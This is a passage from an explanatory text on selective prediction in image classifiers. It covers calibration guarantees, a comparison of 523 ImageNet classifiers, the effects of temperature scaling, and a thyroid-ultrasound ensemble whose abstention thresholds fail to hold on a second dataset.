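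A developer can turn the curve into a guarantee by testing a threshold on labelled images. If the classifier answers 299 of these images without a mistake, the developer can be 95% sure that its error rate above that threshold is below 1%. This holds only for a single threshold chosen in advance, and choosing among many requires a stricter test. Mehrtens and colleagues used such a procedure on the tumour slides and could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000. Very strict thresholds lowered the guaranteed accuracy again, because too few images remained to support a strong guarantee. This guarantee, too, applies only to images from the same source.

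### The study of 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared how well the confidence scores of 523 ImageNet classifiers separate right answers from wrong ones. They begin with an example of why calibration isn't enough. Classifier A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Classifier B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40, but discarding every answer with confidence below 0.5 removes all its mistakes.

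Real networks showed a milder version of this. EfficientNetV2-XL, a convolutional network, was more accurate overall than one of the smaller transformers, but it couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage because too many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers. The smaller transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. The best transformer reached 99% accuracy on the most confident 47% of images. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, improved both calibration and the ranking of errors more than pretraining on a larger dataset did. All 523 networks classified ImageNet's own classes, so the study doesn't show whether these advantages persist after fine-tuning.

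Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling greatly improved the ranking. But Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found almost no benefit with three convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, where averaging five separately trained networks helped much more. Changing the temperature can reverse the order of two images, but only for some combinations of logits among their lower-ranked classes. In their example, with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3), the first image has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (0.576 against 0.512) and the lower confidence at 3 (0.411 against 0.428). As with OOD detection, temperature scaling can't improve abstention when there are only two classes.

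Rabanser and Papernot also tested abstention on tumour slides from a new hospital. The risk-coverage trade-off was further from that of the perfect ordering than it was on familiar slides, and the images that remained after rejecting low-confidence ones were no longer mainly easy.

### Abstention on thyroid scans from another source

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for a fine-tuned ImageNet network in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained ensembles of five ConvNeXt-Tiny networks on cropped ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, with the backbone frozen for the first 15 passes through the data and trainable afterwards. If the five networks disagreed too much about an image, or their average probability of cancer was neither low nor high, the system sent the image to a radiologist. Otherwise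 it recommended a biopsy or suggested that none was needed. The researchers chose the thresholds on 400 images so that 95% of biopsy recommendations and 98% of no-biopsy suggestions would be correct.

Disagreement among the five networks was the weakest of the three uncertainty scores. Its area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.045, compared with 0.031 for plain confidence. One likely reason is that disagreement misses mistakes on ambiguous images for which all five networks give similar, low-confidence predictions.

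They then trained a final ensemble on the original dataset and applied it to a second dataset without changing any thresholds. The table compares results for thresholds that let about 80% of the original images pass the disagreement test:

| | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 5,000 | 614 |
| Share malignant | 71% | 38% |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
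| Biopsy recommendations that were correct | 95% | 62% |
| No-biopsy suggestions | 443, of which 14 malignant | 6, none malignant |

The system referred twice as large a share of images to a radiologist, but the error rate among its remaining recommendations rose from 5% to 38%. With the stricter thresholds that the researchers had chosen as their main test, it referred 84% of images, and 77% of its biopsy recommendations were correct, still far below the 95% target.

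Part of this drop comes from the lower share of malignant nodules in the new dataset. On the original dataset, the system recommended a biopsy for 80% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones. At those rates, with only 38% of nodules malignant, about 83% of biopsy recommendations would be correct. The rest of the drop, from 83% to 62%, must come from changes in how the system handled the images, and the share of benign nodules for which it recommended a biopsy rose to 22%. The nodule markings also differed between the two datasets, which changed the cropping, so differences in scanners and patients may not explain all of the remaining drop.

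Setting new thresholds for the second source would require labelled scans from it, probably more than a few hundred. Even within the original dataset, the probability below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 when Sadib and colleagues repeated the procedure on five different sets of 400 images.
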